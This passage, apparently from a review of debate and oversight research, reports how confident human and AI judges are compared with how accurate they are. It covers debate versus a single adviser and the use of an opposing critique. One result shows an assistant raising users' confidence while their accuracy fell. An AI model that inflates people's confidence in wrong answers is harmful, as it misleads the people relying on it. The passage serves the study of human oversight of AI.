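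Asking judges how confident they are lets researchers set aside doubtful verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Their overall accuracy was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the rest. But in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people's average confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 out of 100 after they talked to the assistant, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. AI judges can be overconfident too. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a debate verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places.

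Khan and colleagues' judges had practised and passed a selection process, but they had also heard both sides. When they heard only one adviser, their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right, and their Brier scores were higher. Results were similar in the COVID-19 experiment, where a single adviser tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong, while debate brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

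An opposing critique can help even without a full debate. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues' critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with a single adviser, and rejected correct ones about as often. Someone who has only an AI system's answer can ask a different model for its best objection and check that objection instead of the whole answer.
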